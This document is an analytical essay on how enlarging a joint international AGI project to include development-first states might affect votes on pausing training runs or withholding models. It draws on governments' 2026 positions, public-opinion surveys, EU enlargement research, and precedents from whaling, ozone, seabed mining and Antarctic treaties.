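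Sierra Leone stands out on the list because it is a poor country with no frontier developer. Its president, Julius Maada Bio, called for stronger cooperation on frontier AI security and demanded a greater African voice in governance, according to the Office of the President of Sierra Leone in *Sierra Leone's President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*. A government that joined a project for those reasons would want a vote, but it might not always use it to slow the project down.

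Only one of the Call's seven non-Western signers, Bahrain, also signed in Paris, compared with four of the thirteen Western signers (Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway). With numbers this small, and only about fifty participants at the meeting, the difference is not evidence that the non-Western governments were less committed.

The declaration from the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, makes the pattern even harder to explain as a split between cautious and ambitious states. The governments that signed it agreed to work on risk-based policies and tools for safety testing. The table compares Computer Weekly's list of those signatories with the signatories of the two texts from 2026.

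| State | Bletchley, November 2023 | First signers of the Call, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | No |
| South Africa, Kazakhstan | No | Yes | No |
| Bahrain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | No | No | Yes |
| India, Brazil, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Rwanda | Yes | No | No |
| United States, China | Yes | No | No |

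India, Brazil and Indonesia, like the United States and China, accepted a general statement about frontier risk in 2023 and stayed off both lists in 2026. Size and ambition in AI seem to fit this pattern better than poverty does. Rwanda and Nigeria are exceptions, but neither has been as definite about a slowdown as India has.

### What people in these countries think

Public opinion is one reason to expect resistance to restraint, because people in many emerging economies like AI much more than people in rich countries do. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of people in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands.

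People can like AI and still want rules for it. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. About three in five people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with two in five in advanced economies. Yet 70% of all respondents thought AI needed regulation.

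The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) adds mixed evidence from surveys in 25 countries that spring. About half of adults in Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, close to the share in the United States. In India, 89% trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 44% in the United States. An Indian government that backed a pause might therefore meet less public suspicion than an American one, though it would have to explain why Indians should wait for a technology that many of them want.

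The Ipsos and KPMG surveys may exaggerate national enthusiasm for AI because they rely mostly on online samples. Ipsos warns that its respondents in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, and such people are probably more likely to use AI at work and profit from it. Pew, which interviews people face to face in many poorer countries, found that only 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in the United States, Japan, France and Germany. People who have heard little about AI can change their opinions of it quickly after an accident.

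The surveys also predate the security incidents of 2026, and support for regulation is very different from support for slowing down. Someone who favours regulation because they want labels on AI-made videos, or a right to appeal when a bank's software refuses a loan, may have no opinion about stopping a training run in Texas.

### A paused run and a withheld model

Development-first states may object to some kinds of restraint and not others, which would reconcile caution with a strong desire for access. A state without frontier laboratories would lose very little from a training pause, since it has no run to pause, but it would lose the use of any model that was withheld.

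India's experience in June 2026 seems to support this. The US government issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company cut off both models worldwide without warning. Later that month, India's delegation raised the matter in Washington at a summit of Pax Silica, the US-led group on AI supply chains. The delegation's leader, S. Krishnan, the top official at the technology ministry, said afterwards that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs" in something India was going to build into its public services (ANI, in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026)). So the ministry that in September saw no reason for India to pause research had tried in June to protect the country's access to American models.

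The distinction between pausing training and delaying release matters less, however, for a country that only uses models, because it waits equally long either way. Suppose a project expects to finish a model in June and release it in July. The release moves to October whether members pause training for three months or finish training and then hold the model back for three months. Such a country can therefore easily accept a training pause only if it can easily wait, in which case it can also easily accept a short delay in release.

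Krishnan objected to a third kind of decision, in which people lose a model they already use. Suppose a country gains 1 unit a month from the current model and would gain another 0.5 a month from the next one. The table compares three decisions that each last three months.

| Decision | What the country loses | Who can use the model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of the next model | 1.5 | Nobody |
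| Hold back the next model once it is finished | 1.5 | The project's staff, and perhaps its leading members |
| Withdraw the current model | 3, plus the cost of interrupted services | Anyone the decision exempts |

The country loses the most from withdrawal, and the figure of 3 doesn't include the work a clinic or tax office has to do to rebuild its software around a different model. The country could lose less if it had a good substitute, such as an older model or one whose weights it could run itself.

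Pausing training and delaying release would keep the country waiting equally long. But nobody can use an unfinished model during a pause, whereas during a delay the project's staff could use the finished model to design its successor, and leading members might use it for intelligence or weapons research. A government that fears falling further behind should therefore prefer a pause in training to a delay in release. This supports part of the original claim, but the reason is fairness between countries, not whether the state has its own laboratory.

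Politics probably has the same effect. Governments can more easily accept a delay to a model that does not yet exist than explain to voters why doctors in California can use a finished one and doctors in Kerala can't. A release decision can also treat countries differently, as the June directive did by singling out foreigners, while a halted training run delays everyone.

Krishnan's account leaves some doubt about whether the American promise covers future models. He told the *South China Morning Post* that access to technology "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*). Read literally, that protects access to models already in use but leaves Washington free to hold back new ones. Krishnan added that the Americans were considering an internal review of models before release, which fits this reading. But he also told ANI that access would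 not be an issue for trusted partners, which could include access to future models. If India joined an AGI project with that broader expectation, it would have reason to vote against withholding a finished model.

A project could reduce the conflict by promising every member continued access to the last model that had passed its safety tests. If members voted to withhold a new model, they would then lose only the improvement, and in an emergency they could fall back on the older one. The promise would need an exception for models found to be dangerous after release. India would presumably want that exception to be narrow and to require advance notice, though an emergency may not leave time for it.

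### What buying a share would change

A state without a frontier laboratory may have little to lose from a pause while it is outside the project, but much more once it joins. In an Intelsat for AGI, new voting members would have to buy equity. If the project cost $1 trillion and investors expected a return of 10% a year, a country with a 1% stake would give up about $83 million for each month that a pause delayed its return, and a country with 15% would give up $1.25 billion. The Emirates might therefore sincerely support a cautious text in September and still resist the first long pause as a shareholder.

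The same calculation applies to the founders, so the newcomers would not necessarily be the least cautious members. But the calculation does make a government's position before it joins a poor guide to its interests afterwards. A design like MAGIC, whose members would not need to buy shares to get a vote, would change those interests less.

The effect could be the opposite for a small investor that mainly values the project's services. If Kenya bought almost no shares but received access to the project's models, the return on its shares would hardly influence its vote. It would weigh the danger of an accident against the benefit of getting the next model sooner, as it presumably does now.

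### How far the positions predict votes

The positions governments took in 2026 predict their votes on some decisions better than on others. Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have asked for compulsory testing before deployment, and they would find it awkward to oppose such a rule inside a project. India would probably resist withdrawing a model that its public services depended on, and would probably also resist a computing limit low enough to cover its own models. None of these governments has taken a position on pausing a frontier training run.

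A state's position may also depend on which part of its government is speaking. Foreign ministers signed the Call on behalf of Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates, while India's answer on slowing down came from its technology ministry. A diplomat gains goodwill by signing a statement and gives up nothing, but a pause would hurt an official who has promised AI tutors by next year. If that official instructed the country's delegate, the diplomat's signature might have little influence on the delegate's position.

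A rough calculation shows how much a signature could still help predict a government's vote. Suppose that half of all governments would vote for a pause when the evidence warranted one, and that 60% of those governments sign a text like the Call. Suppose also that 30% of the others sign it because it commits them to so little. A signer would then have a 67% chance of voting for the pause, and a non-signer a 36% chance.

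Now add six states to the earlier project of nine founders, in which a pause passes by simple majority about 90% of the time.

| Who joins | Chance that the pause passes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% |
| Six signers | 94% |
| Six states about which the project knows nothing | 84% |
| Six non-signers | 71% |

The percentages are invented, and the method could easily misjudge a government, as France's absence from the first list of signers shows. But even a weak signal produces a difference of 23 points between admitting six signers and admitting six non-signers, which is a good reason to assess applicants individually rather than treat "development-first" as a prediction.

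Better evidence would come from promises that require a state to give something up. Before giving an applicant a vote, a project could ask it to accept that a specific test result will halt training for a fixed time, and offer continued access to the last safe model in return. India, whose stated worries are about access, would have no obvious reason to refuse. If it refused anyway, the founders would learn more about how it would likely vote than they could from its absence in September.

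## What enlargement did to decisions in the European Union and in treaties

India and Kenya have never voted on whether to pause a joint AGI project, but researchers have measured how international bodies change as their membership grows. The European Union (EU) began with six members and now has 27. On 1 May 2004 it admitted ten states, eight of them formerly communist and most of them much poorer than the existing fifteen. Economists had already published a forecast of how this would affect EU decisions, which others could later check against what happened.

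### A forecast of paralysis

Most EU laws need a "qualified majority" in the Council of Ministers, where every government has a seat. In *Council Voting in the Constitutional Treaty*, Baldwin and Widgrén (2004) used the passage probability to estimate how enlargement would affect these votes. The passage probability, also called Coleman's measure, is the share of all possible vote combinations that would pass a proposal. With 27 members, a computer has to check about 134 million combinations against every threshold in the rules.

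| Members | Voting rules | Passage probability |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Original | 21.9% |
| 12 | Original, with adjusted weights | 9.8% |
| 15 | Same system | 7.8% |
| 25 | Same system | 2.8% |
| 25 | Nice Treaty, from November 2004 | 3.6% |
| 27 | Nice Treaty | 2.1% |
| 27 | 55% of members with 65% of the population | 12.9% |

The Lisbon Treaty later adopted the rule in the last row, which has applied since 2014. Under it, a proposal passes more easily with 27 members than it did with 12 under the old rule, so the choice of rule can outweigh a doubling of the membership. CEPR's *Pandora's Ballot Box*, a 2007 paper by the same two economists, gives a slightly higher figure of 2.8% for 27 members under the Nice rules, but its own count of about 2.7 million winning combinations out of 134 million works out to about 2%.

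*The Draft Constitutional Treaty's Voting Reform Dilemma* (Baldwin and Widgren, 2003) explains why adding members makes proposals harder to pass under some voting rules but not others. If a proposal needs just half the votes, each winning combination of members is matched by a losing one, so adding members doesn't change the balance. With any higher threshold, the number of blocking combinations grows faster than the number of winning ones. If a proposal needed 60% of members and 60% of the population, going from 25 members to 27 would cut the passage probability from 13.1% to 8.5%.

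They admitted the measure was crude, because the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, does not choose its proposals at random. They still expected the Nice rules to cripple the Council.

### The number of laws

The Council passed a burst of laws just before the new members could vote, then far fewer for the rest of 2004. In CEPR's *Does the EU Need a New Treaty?* (2007), the same economists report that output was also low in 2005 and returned to nearly its old level in 2006. A new Parliament and a new Commission took office at about the same time as the new members joined, which explains some of the slump, but output fell much more than it had after the previous European election.

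Longer periods show less of a break at the enlargement. The Council, alone or with the Parliament, adopted more than 1,200 regulations in the five years to mid-1999 and around 850 in later five-year periods, but most of that drop came before the enlargement. The number of directives, which include many of the most important laws, fell by about a fifth after mid-2004.

In *Gridlock after Enlargement?*, Hertz and Leuffen (2009) counted the laws adopted each month from January 1976 to September 2008, more than 13,500 in total. Average monthly output rose after Greece joined in 1981 and after Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, but fell after each later enlargement. In their statistical models, output fell somewhat as membership grew, mainly in directives and regulations. The decline was smaller than the theories had predicted, and the models based on passage probability performed worse than those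 based on veto players.

The busiest month in the data was December 1985, when the Community adopted 164 acts just before Spain and Portugal joined. Founders of a joint AGI project might similarly rush through a strict safety rule, or a release, before admitting states that might oppose it.

### The speed of laws

Studies differ on whether a larger membership slows EU law-making. *Too Big to Run?* (Hertz and Leuffen, 2011) found that it did, based on every directive, regulation and decision that the Commission proposed between 1976 and 2006. The paper used a Cox model, which estimates how different factors change the chance that a pending proposal will pass at any given moment.

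Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2023), in *The impact of the EU enlargement on the speed of decision-making*, found instead that the EU passed laws faster after the 2004 enlargement. They compared laws adopted in the two years before and after it, allowing for the type of procedure and for how new, complex and urgent each law was. After the enlargement, a pending law was about 23% more likely to pass on any given day. A second method, which looks for a sudden break in a trend, also showed a speed-up. Their results for the 1995 enlargement were too imprecise to show whether decisions became faster or slower.

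Kaveshnikov and Domanov also think it odd that the earlier study found a significant difference between the EU of 25 members and the EU of 12, but not between 25 and 15. They suspect that something other than membership changed over the longer period. That is possible, but two slowdowns could also each be too small to detect and still add up to a detectable one.

Their own design also has a weakness, because they count a law as post-enlargement if the EU adopted it after May 2004, even if negotiations began earlier. An ordinary directive takes about two years, so many laws in their post-enlargement group were largely the work of the fifteen earlier members. Sorting directives by proposal date avoids this problem and also shows no slowdown. More than 60% of those proposed between May 2004 and 2012 passed within two years, compared with slightly under 50% in the previous decade.

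*How the Enlargement Affects European Union Legislative Process* (Kaveshnikov and Domanov, 2024), a follow-up, again found a speed-up in 2004. Overall, the evidence is fairly strong that the Council avoided paralysis, but much weaker on whether ten more members made any single negotiation harder.

### Why the forecast failed

The forecast failed while the Nice rules were still in force, so the later move to easier voting rules cannot explain it.

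One reason is that most EU proposals have broad support by the time governments vote, because the Commission consults governments before drafting them. Suppose each member has one vote and a law needs two-thirds of them. If each government has an 80% chance of voting yes, going from 15 members to 27 raises the chance of passing from 94% to 97%. If each has a 50% chance, the same enlargement cuts it from 15% to 6%. A vote to pause AGI work over ambiguous signs of danger might be closer to the second case.

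According to Kaveshnikov and Domanov, the newcomers' preferences also mostly fell within the range of the old members' preferences, so Tsebelis's absorption rule would apply. East and West divided clearly in only a few fields, such as asylum and climate policy, and some of these became priorities long after 2004. An enlargement can therefore seem harmless for a decade, until a question arises on which the newcomers differ from the old members. In an AGI project, the first proposal for a long pause could raise such a question.

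Even when the newcomers agreed with one another, they often lost. Researchers recorded governments' positions on 115 issues on which at least seven of the twelve states that joined in 2004 and 2007 took a stand, and the newcomers held similar positions on 79. In 28 cases, their positions were close both to one another and to existing policy, but the EU still moved away from that policy in 15. A group of development-first states that wanted training to continue might also lose a vote on pausing if none of them had a veto.

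Shortly before the enlargement, the Council also adopted new rules of procedure, which limited speaking time and encouraged governments to send their positions in writing before a meeting. Governments with similar views were to choose one speaker, and a government that objected was to suggest new wording. Kaveshnikov and Domanov think these changes are the most likely cause of the speed-up. An AGI project could copy them with almost no effort before admitting anyone. More generally, *The impact of enlargement on the balance of power in the Council*, an analysis by the Swedish institute SIEPS, concludes that past enlargements have tended to improve the EU's ability to decide because they prompted reforms.

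A less comforting explanation is that the Commission stopped proposing laws it expected to be rejected. CEPR uses this to explain why the EU passed fewer laws but passed them faster. Suppose that before an enlargement, 60 easy proposals take 10 months each and 40 hard ones take 24, for an average of 15.6 months. Afterwards, the easy ones take 12 months, and the Commission drops the hard ones because they would take three years. The average falls to 12 months even though both kinds of proposal have become slower to pass.

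Safety staff might likewise not ask for a vote on a pause if they expected to lose it, and the project's records would then contain few rejected pauses. A project could guard against this by requiring a vote whenever its evaluators recommend stopping.

### Consensus and weaker decisions

The Council rarely uses its power to outvote a government. According to the Centre for European Reform, ministers agreed unanimously, or with abstentions but no votes against, on more than 80% of decisions between 2010 and 2024, though the share has fallen below 75% in the last two years. Seeking agreement from every government should have made a larger Council even slower than the passage probability implied. It didn't, so governments must either have wanted similar things or have compromised until nobody objected.

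Compromise can allow laws to keep passing but make them weaker. Hertz and Leuffen's *Group Size and Formalization* reports early evidence that outcomes stayed closer to existing policy after the eastern enlargement. Counts of laws don't show this, since a sweeping reform and a minor amendment each count as one. European Sources Online's *How the EU wheels kept on turning* (2007) summarises research based on voting records and 52 interviews, which found that fears of gridlock were unfounded or greatly exaggerated. But the same research, as quoted by CEPR, found that consensus had become "more cumbersome".

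In an AGI project, the equivalent of a weaker law might be a two-week pause when most members wanted three months. The pause would count as a successful decision in any tally of votes, but two weeks might be too short to find out what had gone wrong.

Hertz and Leuffen's 2009 paper also suggests that differences between members matter more than their number. In their simulation, going from 15 members to 25 under unanimity lowers the share of proposals adopted by at most three percentage points if the spread of opinions stays moderate and constant. If the spread also widens by a third, the share falls by about eight points.

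### Letting members in one at a time

Political scientists also worry that a treaty that must suit many states may require little of any of them. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on world trade rules, notes that an organisation that began with demanding rules could also become less effective as it takes in more members.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that the order in which states join can greatly reduce this drawback. It says the states that want the most cooperation should start alone, set demanding rules, and admit others later according to how much cooperation they want.

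For example, suppose an AGI project must decide how many weeks of safety testing to require before each release. It starts with no requirement. Any change needs unanimity, and each state accepts any number at least as close to its ideal as the current rule. Three founders want 12, 10 and 8 weeks, while two other states want 4 and 2.

| How the five states come together | Longest testing period possible | Can the less demanding states shorten it later? |
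|---|---|---|
| All five found the project | 4 weeks | No |
| The three founders start, adopt 10 weeks, then admit the others | 10 weeks, already in force | No, because the founders that want 10 and 12 weeks refuse |

The newcomers have a veto in both rows, but in the second row they can use it only to prevent a further increase, because the stricter rule is already in force. They would have to value membership enough to accept ten weeks of testing, so the method works best when the project has something to offer, such as access to its models.

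The outcome also depends on the voting rule. Under simple majority, the founder that wants eight weeks could vote with the two newcomers to cut the requirement to eight weeks. If two more states that wanted four weeks then joined the project, four of the seven members could cut it to four weeks.

Downs and colleagues compare their argument with the history of the EU and twenty environmental agreements. It is hard to tell from these cases whether the order in which states joined made cooperation deeper, since enthusiastic states would probably join first anyway.

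Sequential admission protects only the pause rules that the founders have already adopted. If they agree in advance that a certain test result halts training, newcomers can't easily remove that trigger. But if each pause needs a new vote, newcomers vote on the same terms as everyone else. Sequential admission also suits test-based triggers better than limits on computing, because members must keep lowering those limits as algorithms improve.

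### Different duties for different members

The trade-off between breadth and depth assumes that every member takes on the same obligations. If obligations can differ, a reluctant state can join without weakening those of other members. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, admitted India in 1948 although India was one of the most protectionist countries in the world. Each member negotiated its own list of tariff cuts, so India's high tariffs did not force the others to raise theirs.

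An AGI project could use this approach for many of its rules. For example, Rwanda might only have to report its advanced chips, while the United States and the Emirates accepted permanent inspectors. But members cannot have different versions of a pause in a single shared training run, because the run either continues or stops. Flexibility in the rest of the treaty would not resolve their disagreement about whether to pause.

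In *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested the trade-off on more than 200 global environmental treaties by measuring how separate features of depth affected the number of states that joined. Precise obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement did not. Treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more members.

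This is encouraging for inspections and supports offering computing power or model access in return for accepting them. It is less encouraging for automatic triggers, which have to be precise to work. The study also measures who joins a treaty, which is weak evidence of how they vote after joining.

### Laws that take years and pauses that take days

The European evidence is most relevant to an AGI project's routine rule-making, such as writing test standards or revising its scaling policy, because these tasks resemble legislation. The EU's legislative record gives little reason to fear that admitting ten or twelve more states would halt this work.

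A pause differs from an ordinary EU law mainly because it is urgent. A 10% slowdown would add more than two months to a directive that takes two years, and researchers could easily miss it among everything else that changed in 2004. If a decision to pause were also delayed by two months, most of a 90-day training run could finish in that time. But if delays are proportional to the length of the decision, a vote that used to take ten days would take eleven, and enlargement would hardly matter. Studies of ordinary EU laws don't show whether the delay in an emergency would be closer to two months or to 10%.

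EU governments also deal with one another on hundreds of laws, so a minister who gives way on fisheries can expect a favour on farming. An AGI project might hold only a few important votes a year, all of them about the same technology. A government that gave way on a pause would have fewer chances to be compensated, so it would have more reason to hold out. Members could partly make up for this by agreeing on compensation beforehand, such as extra computing time on approved models for any state that a pause harms.

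## How bodies that restrict harmful activities changed as they grew

International bodies that exist to limit or forbid an activity resemble an AGI project deciding whether to halt a training run. The EU is less similar, because it mostly regulates activities that its members want to continue. In all five examples here, which deal with whales, the ozone layer, the deep seabed, Antarctica and autonomous weapons, the effect of a wide membership depended on which states joined, how many votes a decision needed, and what happened if members could not agree.

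### How new members helped to ban commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) sets catch limits for whales. It started in 1946 as a "whaler's club" of the 14 biggest whaling nations and now has 88 members, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026). Existing members can't block new ones, because a government can join just by notifying the United States, which holds the treaty.

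Each member of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) has one vote, and a change to the catch limits needs three-quarters of the votes cast, ignoring abstentions. In 1972 a UN conference on the environment called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling by 52 votes to none. According to *Whaling commission is marking its 70th anniversary*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, similar proposals failed to get three-quarters at the IWC in 1972, 1973 and 1974, so hunting continued by default.

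Campaigners then set out to change the commission's membership, and countries that did no whaling began to join. By July 1982 it had 38 members. Japan, backed by the Soviet Union, warned that a ban would break up the commission and revive "a worldwide free-for-all" (Christian Science Monitor's *Whaling authority pushes a touchy ban on hunting* (1982)). On 23 July the members voted for the ban by 25 to 7, with five abstentions.

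The ban needed 24 of the 32 votes cast, or 75%, and got 25. Many of the supporters had joined since 1980, including Antigua, Belize, Costa Rica, Egypt, India, Kenya, Oman and St Lucia. If only those eight had been absent, the vote would have been 17 to 7, or 71% in favour, and the ban would have failed.

None of the eight had a commercial whaling fleet. Brazil and Peru, which had whaling industries, voted against the ban. Having an industry to lose therefore seems to have mattered more than being poor. This is fairly good evidence that states without frontier laboratories might vote to halt a training run. But India and Kenya gave up nothing when they voted to protect whales, whereas many of their citizens hope to benefit from AGI.

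### Why the ban survived a hostile majority

The International Whaling Commission's 1982 decision set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. Members promised to review the ban by 1990, but it would stay in force if they failed to agree. Governments that wanted to resume commercial whaling now needed three-quarters of the votes.

| Vote | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
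| 1982: stop commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 78% |
| 2006: declare the ban "no longer necessary" | 33 | 32 | 51% |
| 2018: Japan's plan to resume commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 40% |

Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* reports that by 2006 enough pro-whaling states had joined the International Whaling Commission to win a simple majority. That majority could pass a resolution criticising the ban on commercial whaling, but lifting the ban would have taken 49 of the 65 votes, 16 more than the pro-whaling states had.

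Japan's 2018 plan would also have let members adopt measures by simple majority, according to Courthouse News. Under that rule, a one-vote majority like the one in 2006 could have ended the whaling ban, and a later majority could have restored it. Barnett (2018) wrote in *Japan's commercial whaling bid rejected by IWC* that the vote rejecting the plan exposed a deep split in the organisation. Japan left the following year.

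The halt's lack of an expiry date probably mattered as much as the three-quarters rule. If members had instead adopted the ten-year halt that the UN conference wanted, starting in 1986, they would have needed three-quarters of the votes to renew it in 1996 and again in 2006, when the whaling side had a majority.

A joint AGI project could likewise keep an existing halt on training after admitting many states that wanted to resume it, if the halt had no end date and lifting it required a large majority. The same majority requirement would make it very hard to adopt a halt in the first place.

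It is less clear how many whales the vote saved. Commercial whaling was already declining in the 1970s because whales had become scarce and consumers' tastes had changed, according to Mongabay. Some national fleets had stopped before the ban. Only Japan, Norway and Iceland have hunted commercially since the late 1980s, and all three had opposed the ban. The IWC therefore restricted an industry most of its members had already given up, whereas the companies building AGI expect their industry to grow enormously.

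### Recruiting members for their votes

Both sides in the whaling dispute brought in allies. By one widely repeated count, 29 countries joined the International Whaling Commission in the years after 2000, 18 of them supporting whaling and 11 opposing it.

That ratio was far too low to lift the ban. Under a three-quarters rule, the side that wants change needs three recruits for every one its opponents find, and the whaling side had fewer than two. The campaigners of the early 1980s needed the same three-to-one ratio, but they could approach many countries that had no whaling fleets.

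Opponents of whaling accused Japan of buying votes with development aid. Japan replied that the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand also gave aid to poor members and had far more influence. Two studies, Miller and Dolšak's *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (2007) and Dippel's *Foreign Aid and Voting in International Organizations* (2015), found a link between Japanese aid and votes for Japan's side.

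Such a link does not prove that aid changed anyone's mind. Japan may have given more to countries that already agreed with it, such as island states that wanted to exploit their own fisheries and resented foreign conservation campaigns. Aid may also have persuaded sympathetic governments to join without changing their opinions. But a recruit's vote counts the same whether it agrees with its sponsor or only wants the money.

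Recruitment could be a serious problem for an AGI project with one vote per state. Suppose the project has twenty members, a pause needs three-quarters of the votes, and training continues by default. If fifteen governments want a pause, it passes with exactly 75%. If the other five bring in one ally, support falls to fifteen of twenty-one, or 71%, and the pause fails. The cautious governments would then have to recruit three new members who support the pause to get back to 75%.

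If training were halted by default and resuming it took a three-quarters majority, the cautious side would have this advantage instead. It could keep training halted by adding one state for every three recruited by governments that wanted to resume.

A leading AI power could also offer recruits cheap access to its models, which would cost it little and attract them more than roads or fishing harbours. It could then threaten to withdraw that access if they voted against its wishes.

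An Intelsat for AGI would be much harder to pack with small allies than the International Whaling Commission, whose members had no say over who joined. A 1% stake would cost a sponsor about $10 billion, and admitting a member would take two-thirds of the votes. The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be open to every nation, has neither protection. It could reduce the danger by making new members wait several years before voting on whether to lift or weaken an existing limit.

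### The ozone treaty and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began with 24 states and the European Community. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including CFCs, which manufacturers then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrial countries first agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. China and India, development-first states in the terms used for AI, stayed out, partly because they expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay more for substitutes.

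The members responded in 1990 by creating the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries face in giving up the chemicals. The fund could, for example, pay for a refrigerator factory to replace machinery that used CFCs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Members also changed the voting rule so that faster cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers need two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Neither group can therefore impose faster cuts on the other. Developing and industrial countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and its decisions also need a majority of each group.

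The Montreal Protocol became stricter as more countries joined. In 1990, members agreed to end CFC use in industrial countries by 2000, and two years later they moved the deadline to 1996. In 2007, with nearly every country in the treaty, they made the deadline for developing countries to give up HCFCs, the milder chemicals that often replaced CFCs, ten years earlier. Members have made such decisions by consensus, but industrial and developing countries each knew that they could block the other group if negotiations failed.

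Scientists kept finding worse damage to the ozone layer, and chemical companies had developed substitutes they wanted to sell, so wider membership was not the only cause of the faster cuts. Developing countries also received about ten extra years to comply, and the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. A treaty can therefore admit states that put economic growth first and still become stricter, when other members pay those states' costs and a tolerable substitute exists.

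An AGI project could offer extra computing time on approved models instead of payments like the fund's, but it would have more trouble finding a substitute for the delayed model. An older model might be good enough for a clinic in Kerala, but it would hardly satisfy a government that wanted AGI to transform its whole economy.

The ozone treaty's default may be easier to copy. Once members have agreed on a timetable, the permitted amount falls on each set date without another vote. A computing limit could work the same way. If it started at 10^27 FLOP and fell threefold a year, to match the rate at which Scher and colleagues estimate algorithms are improving, it would reach about 1.1 × 10^26 after two years and 3.7 × 10^25 after three. States that wanted looser limits would then have to win a vote to stop the reductions, whereas with a fixed limit they would only have to prevent a vote to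 lower it.

### Deep-sea mining and a rule that favours approval

The International Seabed Authority, which has nearly 170 member countries, controls mining on the ocean floor outside national waters. Many of them joined under a deal that included voting rules favorable to mining.

Industrial states had rejected the original seabed rules and agreed among themselves to recognise one another's mining claims (Pecoraro and Shah, 2026). The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) changed those rules. Under it, a plan for exploration or mining first goes to the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts. If the experts recommend approval, the plan stands unless two-thirds of the voting members of the Authority's 36-seat Council reject it. Rejection also requires a majority in each of the Council's voting groups, three of which have only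 four members. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days.

If all 36 members vote, rejecting a mine takes at least 24 votes, including at least three of the four in each small group. The mine therefore goes ahead even if 34 members vote to reject it, as long as the two that vote to keep it belong to the same small group.

Support for pausing deep-sea mining has grown quickly among members of the International Seabed Authority. By October 2024, 32 members had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nations discuss deep seabed mining in international waters amid growing concerns* (2024). The total was 38 in July 2025. Mozambique and Mauritius joined in July 2026, bringing it to 45, WWF (2026) told the Authority's assembly.

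If the 45 held the same share of Council seats as of the whole membership, they would have nine or ten, far fewer than the 24 needed to reject a plan. Even if they won over fifteen more Council members, two supporters of mining in the right group could still block the rejection.

The Authority has so far issued 31 contracts for exploration but none for commercial mining. Campaigners' main advantage is that the Authority has never finished its mining code, the rules for commercial extraction, which the Council must adopt by consensus. Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the Council delayed the code again in July. Disagreement over the code therefore delays mining, even though a recommended plan goes ahead when members disagree about it. This delay may not last, because the 1994 agreement also lets a company apply before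 the code is ready if a member state has requested the rules and the Council has missed a two-year deadline to adopt them.

A rule like this would be dangerous in an AGI project if it protected the technical board's approvals of training runs but not its orders to pause. Admitting cautious states would then do little to stop a risky run.

Britain, France, Germany and Brazil all supported some form of ban or pause on deep-sea mining while holding exploration contracts, and Brazil then gave its contract up (Southern Fried Science's *What I'm watching for at this month's ISA meeting*). This is modest evidence against the worry that any state that bought shares in an AGI project would oppose a pause. But nobody has yet made a profit from mining under an exploration contract, so governments may find it easier to question mining now than after companies have built the ships and begun selling the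 metal.

The 1994 concessions also failed to win over the United States, which still has not joined. By July 2026 it had begun licensing deep-sea mining on its own, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). The founders of an AGI project might similarly weaken their rules to attract a powerful state that stays out anyway.

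### Consensus in Antarctica

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. By 1991, 26 had a say in decisions, among them Brazil, China and India, which had gained that right in the 1980s by doing research there. They decide by consensus, so each has a veto.

The group's members had promised not to mine while they negotiated, and in 1988 they agreed on a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Australia and France announced in 1989 that they would not ratify the convention, and it could not take effect without them. In 1991 the members banned mining altogether.

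The two states that stopped the Antarctic mining convention were founders. The states that joined in the 1980s were not needed to stop mining, and they did not prevent the ban. The case is useful mainly as an example of a veto supporting restraint. Mining was already on hold, so the two founders' refusals kept it on hold and gave opponents time to get a ban.

Vetoes have had the opposite effect in the ocean around Antarctica, where a separate commission of 27 members manages fishing by consensus. Boats may fish in an area, within the ordinary limits, unless the members agree to close it. Russia and China have repeatedly rejected proposed marine reserves off East Antarctica, in the Weddell Sea and near the Antarctic Peninsula. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the commission, and China joined in 2007. China's entry thus added a second veto, but Russia could have blocked the reserves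 alone.

In 2016 all members did agree to create a large reserve in the Ross Sea. It took effect in 2017 and lasts 35 years, so every member will have to consent again for it to continue past 2052.

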